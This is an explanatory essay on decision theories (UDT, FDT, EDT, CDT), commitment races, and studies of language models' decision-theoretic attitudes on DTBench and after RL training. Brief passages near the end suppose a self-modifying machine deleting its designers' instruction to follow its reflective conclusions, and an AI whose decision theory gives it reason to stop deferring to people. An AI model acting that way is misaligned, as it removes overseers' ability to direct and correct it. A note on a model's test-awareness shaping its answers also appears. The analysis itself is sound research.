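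The philosopher William MacAskill objects to judging choices by a prior in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Her prior favors avocado, but she should obviously choose hummus. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replies in the comments that a policy can depend on what the agent learns. Even by her prior, "eat whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "eat avocado". UDT differs from ordinary updating only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where it observes something else, as it does when Omega predicts that response.

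### Why a UDT agent keeps its rule

Suppose a UDT agent could rewrite itself to follow some other policy. It would judge the rewrite by $P_0$, and it already follows the policy that scores highest by $P_0$, so it has no reason to make the change. Later observations won't give it a reason, because they don't change $P_0$. The time of the rewrite doesn't matter either. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. treats scans made before that time differently from scans made after it, but a UDT agent counts every prediction that depends on its policy, regardless of when the scan was made.

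This argument assumes, among other things, that payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how it decides, since even a UDT agent would give up its theory if someone rewarded it enough for doing so.

The agent must also be able to find the best policy without using any time or computing power. MacAskill says that no human brain could run CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, and that people rely on rough rules that are much easier to follow. A UDT agent with limited computing power might therefore replace much of its reasoning with such rules. It would still endorse the prior it used to choose them, but an observer might not recognise its behaviour as UDT.

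Demski claims that UDT is optimal only for single-player games, in which chance and fixed rules determine everything outside the agent's control. Predictors can be part of such a game if they only respond to the agent's policy. The claim doesn't cover opponents who choose their own policies, or agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

Within these limits, programmers can build agents that choose policies. The program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* keeps a list of candidate policies and scores all of them at every step. It then passes the environment both the best-scoring policy and an act drawn from it, so a simulated predictor can respond to the policy itself.

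### A prior that evidence never changes

UDT doesn't specify a prior. A commenter on Nesov's post invents No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega, but nothing to anyone who would have paid. If *p* is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

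| Prior probability of No-mega | Value of paying Omega | Value of refusing Omega | UDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3,960 | $2,000 | pay |
| 50% | $2,475 | $5,000 | refuse |

Two UDT agents with these priors can disagree forever. Suppose each agent has a box, and either Omega or No-mega comes out of it, the same one every day. Omega tosses a new coin each day and plays the usual game. No-mega pays each day according to what the agent would have done if Omega had been coming out all along. In fact, both boxes contain Omega. The first agent pays whenever the coin lands tails and gains $4,950 a day on average, while the second always refuses and gains nothing.

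After the first morning, both agents know that No-mega isn't in the box and never will be. They agree about every fact, including how much richer the first is getting. The second still refuses to pay, because its prior gave No-mega a 50% chance and it never revises the weights it uses to judge policies. It doesn't want to rewrite itself either. A CDT or EDT agent that began with the same 50% prior would do better, because once it had seen Omega, it would bind itself to pay from then on.

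One reply in the comments is that a sensible prior gives little weight to No-mega. Meeting Omega should be much more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega watches, and there could just as easily be another being who rewards the people No-mega ignores. This may be right, but UDT itself doesn't settle which priors are reasonable. Evidence corrects an ordinary agent's bad prior, but a UDT agent's prior works more like a goal, since it permanently determines how much each possible world counts.

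*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, acknowledges that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". The proposed repair lets an agent make some changes to the probabilities it uses to judge policies, without updating fully on the evidence. Such an agent might eventually stop refusing Omega. But someone has to decide which changes to allow, and an agent that allows too many will stop paying after tails, as EDT does.

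Intelligence makes the choice of prior harder. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi in place of a coin, with even digits counting as heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each outcome a probability of one half and adopts a policy of paying. A more powerful agent might calculate the digit before it considers any policy, find that it is odd, and conclude that a policy of paying could not earn $10,000. If an agent using UDT judges policies by what it believed before it did any mathematics, it has to evaluate them from a state of great ignorance. If it judges them by what it believed after some amount of calculation, a faster agent may refuse to pay when a slower one would pay.

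### The bomb in the left box

In MacAskill's main counterexample to FDT, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking that box means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she explained that she had predicted "right" and so had put the bomb in the left box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

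CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. MacAskill says an FDT agent takes the left box and burns. If its decision procedure chose "left", the simulation would have chosen "left" too, and there would have been no bomb. He argues that this choice violates a principle any decision theory should respect: an agent that is certain of the result of each option should take the one with the best result.

The policy of taking the left box looks good when judged in advance. Taking the right box always costs $100, while taking the left box costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, in which case the agent burns to death. The probability of a mistake is 10⁻²⁴, so taking the right box is the better policy only if burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

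Demski therefore compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and lost, which doesn't show that the bet was foolish. He also thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, because judging a policy involves weighing how likely each situation is. But unlike the gambler, who has already placed his bet, the agent can still take the right-hand box. Demski's reply is therefore convincing only if one already believes that a rational agent should follow the policy that was best in advance.

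Another commenter asks what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, the two sides agree that the best policy is to take the left box when it looks empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb, and UDT recommends this too. If the simulated agent did see a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether it is real or simulated. A selfish agent would then take the right box, because taking the left box will kill it if it is real, and its choice doesn't matter to it if it is simulated, since the simulation will end either way.

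The commenter says that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness. UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person is "me". A UDT agent therefore cares about its copies even if it is otherwise selfish. Another commenter suggests that a selfish agent could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies in its own position. That agent would take the right box, but the first commenter replies that it would have changed what it cares about. So some goals can't be combined with UDT unless someone first translates them into a different form. The first commenter considers this a problem for applying UDT to people, but less of one for AI systems, which needn't have selfish values.

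Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), uses a milder example. A person can avoid ruin with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer and will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. A commenter replies that FDT agents still do better, since the blackmailer usually leaves them alone. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he prefers to compare the theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and thinks CDT generally does better.

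He also describes a case where FDT agents seem to do worse on average. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and happy. But if children inherit their parents' decision theory, the FDT agents will have descendants and the CDT agents will have none, so a theory can spread even though it makes the agents who follow it worse off.

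Schwarz adds that an engineer could get most of FDT's advantages by giving a CDT agent different goals. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission would refuse blackmail, and one that cares about its twin as much as itself would cooperate with it. These goals wouldn't make the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise. Refusing blackmail is therefore poor evidence that an agent follows FDT or UDT.

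*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT, arguing that objections such as the Bomb case come from confusion about Newcomb-like problems. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) replies on behalf of philosophers and claims that nearly all of them think FDT's supporters are wrong about decision theory in particular.

### Supposing that a procedure gave a different answer

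A deterministic procedure has only one output for a given input, so an FDT agent that imagines a different output has to suppose something mathematically false. Logical decision theorists call the results of such suppositions logical counterfactuals.

Schwarz says there are no good models for supposing that FDT chooses an act it doesn't in fact choose. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and then reject the supposition. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if FDT in fact takes one box, this approach makes both "if FDT took two boxes, box B would be empty" and "if FDT took two boxes, box B would hold a million dollars" true. He also asks whether supposing a different answer to one problem leaves the procedure's answers to other problems unchanged. If it doesn't, an agent might choose an act because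 of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which doesn't require supposing anything impossible.

Demski agrees that the difficulty is serious and says it would seem damning if some other theory avoided it, but he doubts that any does. A CDT agent that is a computer program must also imagine a deterministic machine doing something it won't do, and an EDT agent may be able to prove which act it will take before it chooses. He points to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. So far it has produced conditionals closer to EDT's than to what FDT needs.

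*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) claims to capture some of FDT's core intuitions without logical counterfactuals. Its agent is uncertain which universe it inhabits and which policy it is running. It treats the act it is considering as evidence about both, so it can take its similarity to other agents into account. The paper classifies this as a form of action-evidential decision theory, so the agent would presumably refuse to pay Omega, as EDT does.

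FDT also requires a criterion for which systems run the agent's procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". He thinks no further fact settles which description is correct, so whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure depends on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's machine.

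Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. MacAskill argues that FDT would then treat the correlation as it treats the smoking lesion and take both boxes, although the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against weak predictors. He also suggests that the connection might be partial. If 10% of Scots choose because of a fairy tale that also influenced the agent, then supposing that the agent chose differently means supposing that those 10% did too, which may be too few to have changed the prediction.

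Demski thinks we need facts about which computations a system performs for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. But nobody has supplied a general test for which computations a system performs. Two agents could therefore share a prior, goals and FDT's formula, and still choose differently because they disagree about which systems are running their procedure. Neither would have a reason to adopt the other's view, since each would judge the switch by its current view.

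### Races to commit first

An agent that chooses a policy faces a further problem when other agents do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) compares this problem to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

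Suppose two agents have to divide $10. Each can adopt a policy of insisting on $8 whatever it learns about the other, or a flexible policy that responds to what it learns. A flexible agent accepts $2 if the other insists on $8, and splits the money evenly if the other is also flexible.

| | Other insists | Other is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent insists | $0 each | agent $8, other $2 |
| Agent is flexible | agent $2, other $8 | $5 each |

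If an agent assigns probability *q* to the other insisting, then insisting is worth 8(1 − *q*) dollars and flexibility is worth 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), so insisting is better whenever *q* is below 60%. Two agents that both put *q* at 50% will both insist and get nothing. If they knew they were running the same procedure, under UDT they would both be flexible and get $5 each. The risk of both insisting is greatest between agents that are too different to treat each other as copies.

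Each agent also has a reason to fix its policy before it learns about the other. If it learns that the other has committed to insisting, giving in will look better than getting nothing, and an opponent who foresees this will insist. Kokotajlo therefore defines who is "first" by what each agent has learned about the other rather than by time. He says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it early. But an agent that does it early has thought less about which commitments are wise.

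In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for fair division, but they sometimes give different results. Many years later the systems meet, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war.

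An obvious objection is that highly intelligent agents would see this coming. Kokotajlo answers that they may have to commit before they are intelligent enough to see it. They would all be better off if everyone thought longer, but each gains by committing slightly before the others. Another objection is that an agent rash enough to fall for this argument would also fall for sillier ones, and so be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he wasn't able to commit himself.

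When both agents insist, neither exploits the other, because neither gets any money. Each does badly by its own goals, as two CDT agents do when they defect against each other. When only one insists, the result is closer to exploitation. A UDT agent whose prior puts *q* at 70% expects $2.90 from being flexible and $2.40 from insisting, so it is flexible, and a rival who knows this can safely demand $8. An LDT agent can similarly demand $9.99 from a CDT agent's descendants. If the rival made threats instead of bargaining over a shared $10, it could take money that the agent already had. The UDT agent would foresee all this and still have no reason to rewrite itself, because under its prior, stubborn opponents are common and giving in to them is the best policy. So reflective stability doesn't protect an agent from exploitation by someone who knows its prior.

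## Language models of differing capability

The agents discussed so far follow a decision rule because someone gave them one. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a huge amount of human writing and then gets further training on particular tasks, and nobody writes a decision rule into it. Its recommendations in Newcomb's problem are a by-product of that training, so comparing stronger and weaker models gives a rough test of the tendency reading. If greater intelligence makes no decision theory more likely, stronger models should favour each theory about as often as weaker ones do.

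### Skill and attitude

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) separates a model's understanding from its preferences. Capability questions, such as what CDT recommends in a particular case, have answers that causal and evidential theorists should agree on. Theorists disagree on the answers to attitude questions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example of an attitude question in which two exact copies play a prisoner's dilemma, the second without observing the first one's choice, and the model has to pick "cooperate" or "defect".

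The dataset, now called DTBench, has since grown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. A second expert checked every answer. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right.

The 2024 paper found that models with higher capability scores tended to agree more with EDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal study from early 2026, reports that one-boxing also correlated with higher scores on two general measures of ability, the MMLU exam and the Chatbot Arena rankings. Those models are long out of date, but the link between capability and agreement with EDT appeared again when the test was repeated on Anthropic's recent models, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary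 on the card for an earlier model, describes the results in that card as lying almost on a straight line.

A linear trend across one company's models is weaker evidence than it looks. The company's newer models are usually more capable, so anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next would correlate with capability too. The capability questions are also getting too easy to show whether the trend continues. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly.

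### EDT or FDT?

DTBench scores attitudes only by agreement with EDT and CDT. FDT nearly always gives the same answer as EDT on these questions, so the trend towards EDT could equally be a trend towards FDT.

Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. Anthropic suggests that the model may be leaning towards FDT and agreeing with EDT mostly by coincidence. But only those 12 cases distinguish the two theories, and the model itself judged what FDT recommends because the dataset has no expert labels for it. A model that brings up FDT unprompted may also be more inclined to follow it than one that doesn't.

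Results for Claude Opus 4.7 fit this suggestion less well. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the dataset's team sorted the 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT, leaving out questions that also test something besides decision theory. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so the model departed from both. Only two were cases where ordinary EDT and FDT give different answers as they do over the termite letter. One of the 13 resembled a smoking lesion problem, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, which both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence reject.

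Attitudes are hard to measure, as one omitted question shows. In it, an AI assistant notices that a learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone could favour EDT and still think that no warning is necessary.

### Better reasoning or familiar text

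If EDT or FDT is correct, stronger models might favour its answers because they reason better. Anthropic has some evidence for this. When it let models use more computation per question, their capability scores and agreement with EDT both rose. Each model's training was the same regardless of how much computation it used, so differences in training data can't explain this result.

The texts a model has read can still matter, because a model that thinks for longer has more opportunity to recall them. In one transcript, Mythos 5 refuses to pay in the $100 million version of XOR Blackmail, as CDT and FDT recommend. It then names Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as the source of the problem, notes that they recommend refusing, and adds "The expected answer: No." Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

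A lean towards one-boxing probably doesn't come from the views of professional philosophers. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* cites a 2020 survey in which about 39% of them took both boxes, the most common answer. But one-boxing may be more common among people who write about decision theory online, for example on LessWrong, where FDT and UDT have many supporters. A stronger model might remember more of this writing and recognise more often when it applies. That alone could produce the association between capability and one-boxing, even if no model had worked out which theory is better.

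The same study put Newcomb's problem to seven models from different companies, and all seven took one box. It then asked whether they would change their answer if box B could hold at most $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, Qwen declined to give a personal answer, and the other four still took one box.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is now worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. EDT and FDT therefore recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok got roughly these figures and took one box anyway. The study calls this "more principled", but none of the three theories recommends it at that accuracy, so it looks more like attachment to a familiar answer. The study is presented as only an exploration and suggests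 that a rigorous version would need thousands of runs per model, so one answer shows little about Grok in general.

### What a learner can discover from reward

Further training could also push a model towards one theory. Human raters may prefer answers that sound cooperative, which would favour EDT and FDT. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, may instead favour CDT. Anthropic mentions the argument that it could do so because many reinforcement learning algorithms select the acts that cause high reward.

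The learners that Bell and colleagues study, which favour the act with the highest estimated reward, show how this can happen. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability *p* of taking one box, and she fills the opaque box with that probability. With smaller prizes, the average rewards are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one box:}\quad & 10p\\
\text{two boxes:}\quad & 10p+5\\
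\text{whole policy:}\quad & p(10p)+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p
\end{aligned}$$

A learner that starts at *p* = 0.9 averages 9.5. It correctly learns that two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, so it takes two boxes more often. The opaque box is then full less often, but two-boxing still yields 5 more. If the learner keeps trying both acts, it can only settle on always taking two boxes, which yields 5, although always taking one would yield 10.

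More experience doesn't help, because the learner's estimates of each act's reward under its current policy are already accurate, and it never compares that policy with another. A learner that tried whole policies and compared their average rewards would find that the average, 5 + 5*p*, rises with *p*, and would end up taking one box. The original kind of learner could also keep one-boxing if it stopped experimenting early, because it would then never learn the reward for two-boxing.

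The result depends on what the predictor responds to. Bell and colleagues point out that the learner faces an ordinary learning problem if the predictor instead predicts each individual act with fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise in a way that surprises her. One-boxing then earns more on average, so the same learner can discover that it is better. Someone who watched only its choices would take it for a CDT agent in the earlier case and an EDT agent in this one.

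Sometimes these learners never settle on a policy. In the learning version of Death in Damascus, Death responds to the man's policy. Suppose a learner usually picks the city with the better estimate and tries the other occasionally, but less often over time. While it mostly stays in Damascus, Aleppo is safer, so its estimates eventually favour Aleppo. Once it mostly goes to Aleppo, Damascus becomes safer and the estimates shift back. The only stable policy is to choose each city half the time, which this learner can't do because it always strongly favours one. Other learners vary their choices more smoothly, but Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which such a learner also fails to settle. The problem's only stable policy is an even mix of the acts, and a learner near that mix tends to move further from it.

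Two learners with the same rule and unlimited experience can also settle on different policies. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent who follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. A learner that always chooses *b* earns nothing when it tries *a*, so it has no reason to change. Another that always chooses *a* earns twice as much.

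### Training a model towards CDT

In a prisoner's dilemma against one's own policy, the only stable policy is to defect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model, Kimi K2.6, on such dilemmas. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers from Kimi and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

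Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each of those scores about 0.47, while each defecting answer scores 1.6, so training makes defection more common. The gap is about 1.13 however many answers cooperate. Once every answer defects, each scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated. Kimi's training used a different algorithm from the learners in Bell and colleagues' theorem, but it had the same limitation of comparing acts within a policy rather than comparing policies.

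The training also changed Kimi's opinions. Afterward, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The rewards depended on whether Kimi cooperated or defected, not on how well it understood decision theory. This suggests that a developer can shift a capable model's attitude without waiting for its capability to change, as we would expect on the possibility reading.

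It also makes the association harder to explain by reinforcement learning of this kind, because such training pushes models towards CDT, whereas stronger models tend away from it. The researchers think it very unlikely that developers train their released models in games that directly mirror the twin's dilemma. More general training with several agents may have a similar, though perhaps much weaker, effect, which later training might reverse.

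### Separating the explanations

Most of this evidence concerns what models say about decision problems, and their answers can depend heavily on the wording. Before its training, Kimi never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it agreed 18 times. Yet when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi never said yes, before or after training, although most people on LessWrong recommend cooperating. In the same study, Fable 5 and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each named FDT as its preferred theory 100 times out of 100. This doesn't guarantee that either would act on FDT when cooperating with a copy might leave it worse off.

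Researchers could test whether larger models favour EDT's answers because they reason better or because they have learned more from discussions of decision theory in their training text. They could train models of several sizes on two versions of the same text, one with all discussion of decision theory removed. The test questions would have to explain each theory, because models trained on the filtered text wouldn't know the names. If the larger of these models still favoured EDT's answers more than the smaller ones did, better reasoning would be the more likely explanation. The discussions would be the more likely cause if the pattern appeared only in models trained on the full text. Testing every model before and after its later training would show how much that stage contributes to the preference for EDT.

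The problems should also include cases where a remembered answer is wrong. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking two boxes if the predictor is right 50% of the time and one box if she is right 51% of the time. A model that follows EDT should change its answer accordingly, while one that repeats the famous answer would take one box in both cases.

Researchers could test whether models act on their stated views by having them play for rewards that matter to the rest of their task, without presenting the game as a test. Some partners would be real copies of the model, and others would be unrelated programs whose moves don't depend on how the model reasons. An EDT or FDT agent that cared only about its own reward would cooperate with the copies and defect against the unrelated programs, if it could tell them apart. A CDT agent with the same goal would defect against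 both. A model that cooperated with everyone might be doing so out of kindness, whatever its decision theory.

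## Whether further reflection would bring the theories together

The Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treated finding the right decision theory as a problem to solve before anyone built a superintelligent machine. Eli Tyre asks on LessWrong why the problem couldn't wait. The Institute expected the first self-improving AI to start with many flawed parts and replace them as it became more capable. Such an AI could notice, as the Institute's researchers had, that its decision theory made it exploitable, and fix that too. If so, agents that start with different decision theories should become more alike as they become more intelligent.

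Yudkowsky answers that there are "multiple fixpoints in decision theory", meaning several rules that an agent would keep if it followed them. A CDT agent that improves itself would adopt Son-of-CDT, not FDT, so self-improvement needn't produce the theory that designers want, just as it needn't produce the goals they want. Rob Bensinger justifies the research differently. He says the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT suggested that people misunderstand something basic about decision-making, and clearing this up might help explain how optimisation works in general. According to him, MIRI's main worry was never that someone would build CDT into an AI.

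### Comparisons with values and beliefs

One commenter in Tyre's discussion thinks decision theories are probably more like values than empirical beliefs, because there is no reason to think all sufficiently intelligent beings will arrive at the same one. The commenter's evidence is that CDT and EDT agents rewrite themselves into different things. Another commenter finds this view extremely unlikely, and asks whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead an agent to cooperate with copies of itself.

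The commenters don't seem to disagree about what the agents would do. The second commenter accepts that a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate only with twins that the rewrite can affect, but still expects a great deal of convergence. The commenter says that people's standards of evidence don't converge completely either, yet people don't conclude from this that beliefs are like values.

The commenter compares decision theories to prior probabilities. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three-quarters of the time. One observer gives the biased coin a probability of 50%, another gives it 0.1%, and a third rules it out. After 100 tosses with 75 heads, the first is almost certain that the coin is biased and the second is 99.8% sure, but the third still thinks it is fair, and no evidence could change that. The commenter expects decision theories to form classes in a similar way,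 and guesses that all actual minds will fall into one class, but adds that nobody has studied this.

Some convergence within classes seems likely. Suppose two CDT agents rewrite themselves at different times. If predictors gradually stop using information from the period between the rewrites, the two agents will come to act alike in nearly every case, though their rules will never become the same. Time won't bring either of them closer to an EDT agent's successor, which will still cooperate with distant strangers when they won't.

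The analogy is weaker at explaining how agents would move from one class to another. The first two observers come to agree because they learn from coin tosses in the same way. A CDT agent and an EDT agent can also learn in the same way, but their disagreement isn't about the evidence.

A decision theory does not fit easily into the usual division between beliefs and values. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* observes that people apply the notions of right and wrong more readily to beliefs than to values, and that the two correspond roughly to the probabilities and utilities in expected-utility theory. It mentions Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an idealised humanity would want, correcting people's false beliefs but treating their values with much more respect. A decision theory is neither a probability nor a utility, so the designers of such an AI would have to decide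 whether a person's two-boxing is an error to correct or a preference to respect.

The claim that decision theories are like values could mean that none of them is correct, or that intelligent agents won't all adopt the same one. Either could be true without the other. Son-of-CDT might be a mistake that its followers never correct, in which case agents could keep following different theories even though one is correct. And if no theory were correct, every surviving agent might still follow the same one because agents with other theories had gone broke.

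The commenter who expects convergence also doubts that values vary as freely as the comparison assumes. Humans, and probably the AIs they build, have only a partial representation of what they want. Working out the rest takes a lot of reasoning, which depends on their decision theory and standards of evidence, so if those converge, their values could become more alike too.

### Self-modification and philosophical reflection

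An agent can use its present decision theory to choose a successor, as the CDT agent does at 7 a.m. It can also think about which theory is correct and adopt the answer, even if its present theory advises against the change. The first process leads from CDT to son-of-CDT, but it is much harder to say where such reflection would lead.

People can approve of a rewrite without changing their philosophical views. One LessWrong commenter asked a few two-boxers what program they would write to play Newcomb's problem if the predictor could read its code before filling the boxes. They said they would make it take one box. CDT recommends writing such a program, so their answer doesn't suggest that they had come to doubt CDT.

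Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory for many years, thinks philosophical reflection might take an agent further than self-modification. In a 2012 discussion of Armstrong's paper on general purpose intelligence, he suggested that an agent might need "philosophical ability", meaning something like the ability to solve confusing problems that can't easily be formalised, to improve itself beyond a certain level. He suggested that this ability might also lead every agent that had it to adopt a particular goal. He claimed only that nobody knew enough about philosophy to call this very unlikely.

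His evidence was that the minds we can observe or reason about clearly seem to have both abilities or neither. Humans use philosophical argument both to improve their decision theories and to choose their goals. Animals, narrow AI programs and idealised expected-utility maximisers do neither.

Another commenter replied that an agent with a definite goal wouldn't abandon it for philosophical reasons, because that wouldn't serve the goal. Dai answered that such an agent wouldn't change its decision theory for philosophical reasons either, "which potentially limits its power". The commenter pointed out that a CDT agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem would switch to a better theory. Dai agreed, but said the agent would then be stuck with a rule that can't cooperate with agents who lived before the change or in other possible worlds. An agent that can do philosophy might escape this limit.

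Armstrong asked what the word "philosophical" contributed to Dai's argument, since few people would find it plausible that mathematical ability leads every agent to the same goal. He also objected that some decision theories can be worse than others without any being the best. A contradictory system of mathematical axioms is inferior, but that doesn't mean one system is better than all the rest. He added that philosophical progress seemed to have taught people how to make better decisions given a goal, not how to have better goals. This counts against Dai's suggestion about goals, but reflection could still bring decision theories together even if goals continue to differ.

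Reflection changes what a machine does only if the machine acts on the conclusions. A designer could program a machine to follow CDT for now and switch to whatever theory it eventually judges correct. But if the machine can rewrite itself, it will use CDT to decide whether to keep this instruction. Suppose it expects a 30% chance that reflection will lead it to FDT, and it will play Newcomb's problem with a predictor who already scanned it long ago. According to CDT, switching to FDT would cost it $1,000 in that game and gain it nothing. The instruction therefore has an expected cost of $300, and the machine has a reason to delete it unless it expects some other benefit from reflection.

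A machine certain that reflection would vindicate CDT would expect no such loss, so it could leave the instruction in place, start thinking, and change its mind. So the better a CDT agent is at forecasting its own philosophical conclusions, the more likely it is to protect itself from them.

The commenter who compares decision theories to values suggests leaving the question to people. AIs could avoid acts that depend on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and could help people work out which one they endorse. The commenter has no opinion on whether this is more promising for decision theories than for values. The approach also requires the AI to keep deferring to people, and its own decision theory might give it a reason to stop.

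### Whether a machine could do the philosophy

Dai thinks that ideally the first self-improving AI would solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy. In 2019 he wrote that any theory people devise might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, or might leave an AI too slow to make the commitments that bargaining requires. He would rather a machine use its superhuman computing power to find and fix such flaws than to follow any particular theory, at least until its own philosophical work gave it reason to do otherwise.

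Yudkowsky had rejected plans of this kind in 2012. He said philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because they are well-specified questions that take too much computation for one human mind. He thought anyone who had the right procedure could probably find the answer with relatively little computing power. As an illustration, he asked readers to imagine someone who claimed to have written a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

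This is a strong objection to a designer who claims to have written down a method for doing philosophy. It is weaker against a machine that learns from human examples, since people also do philosophy without being able to state their method. But its designers would have trouble checking the machine's conclusions. If it concluded that FDT was correct, they couldn't easily tell whether it had found a good argument or picked up a common opinion from its training.

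Dai also worries about error, but less that an AI will settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it will make a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long. If the other agent expects this, it has an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal that favours it, because the AI will see the commitment in the simulation and then have a reason to give in. An AI could make this mistake while still investigating how to bargain.

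In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discuss whether AI systems' skill at philosophy and strategy will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. Dai has proposed using a pause in AI development to work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, or to find other ways to make AI systems better at philosophy.

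Competition could leave an agent little time for further reflection, because agents have an incentive to commit early, as *The Commitment Races problem* describes. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic about superintelligent agents, and argues that an agent committed to demanding everything has no power over distant agents it can't communicate with. Such an agent is either as stupid as a rock or the creation of more intelligent beings, in which case others will bargain with its creators instead. The argument would reduce the advantage of building a stubborn successor, but it assumes that distant agents can work out who created whom.

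Another participant in the debate about commitment races suspects that there may be no simple algorithm like CDT, EDT or UDT that does well among many different agents that learn about one another, make commitments and rewrite themselves. The people best at this kind of bargaining might outperform any of these algorithms. If so, intelligent agents might acquire similar bargaining skills without agreeing on an algorithm.

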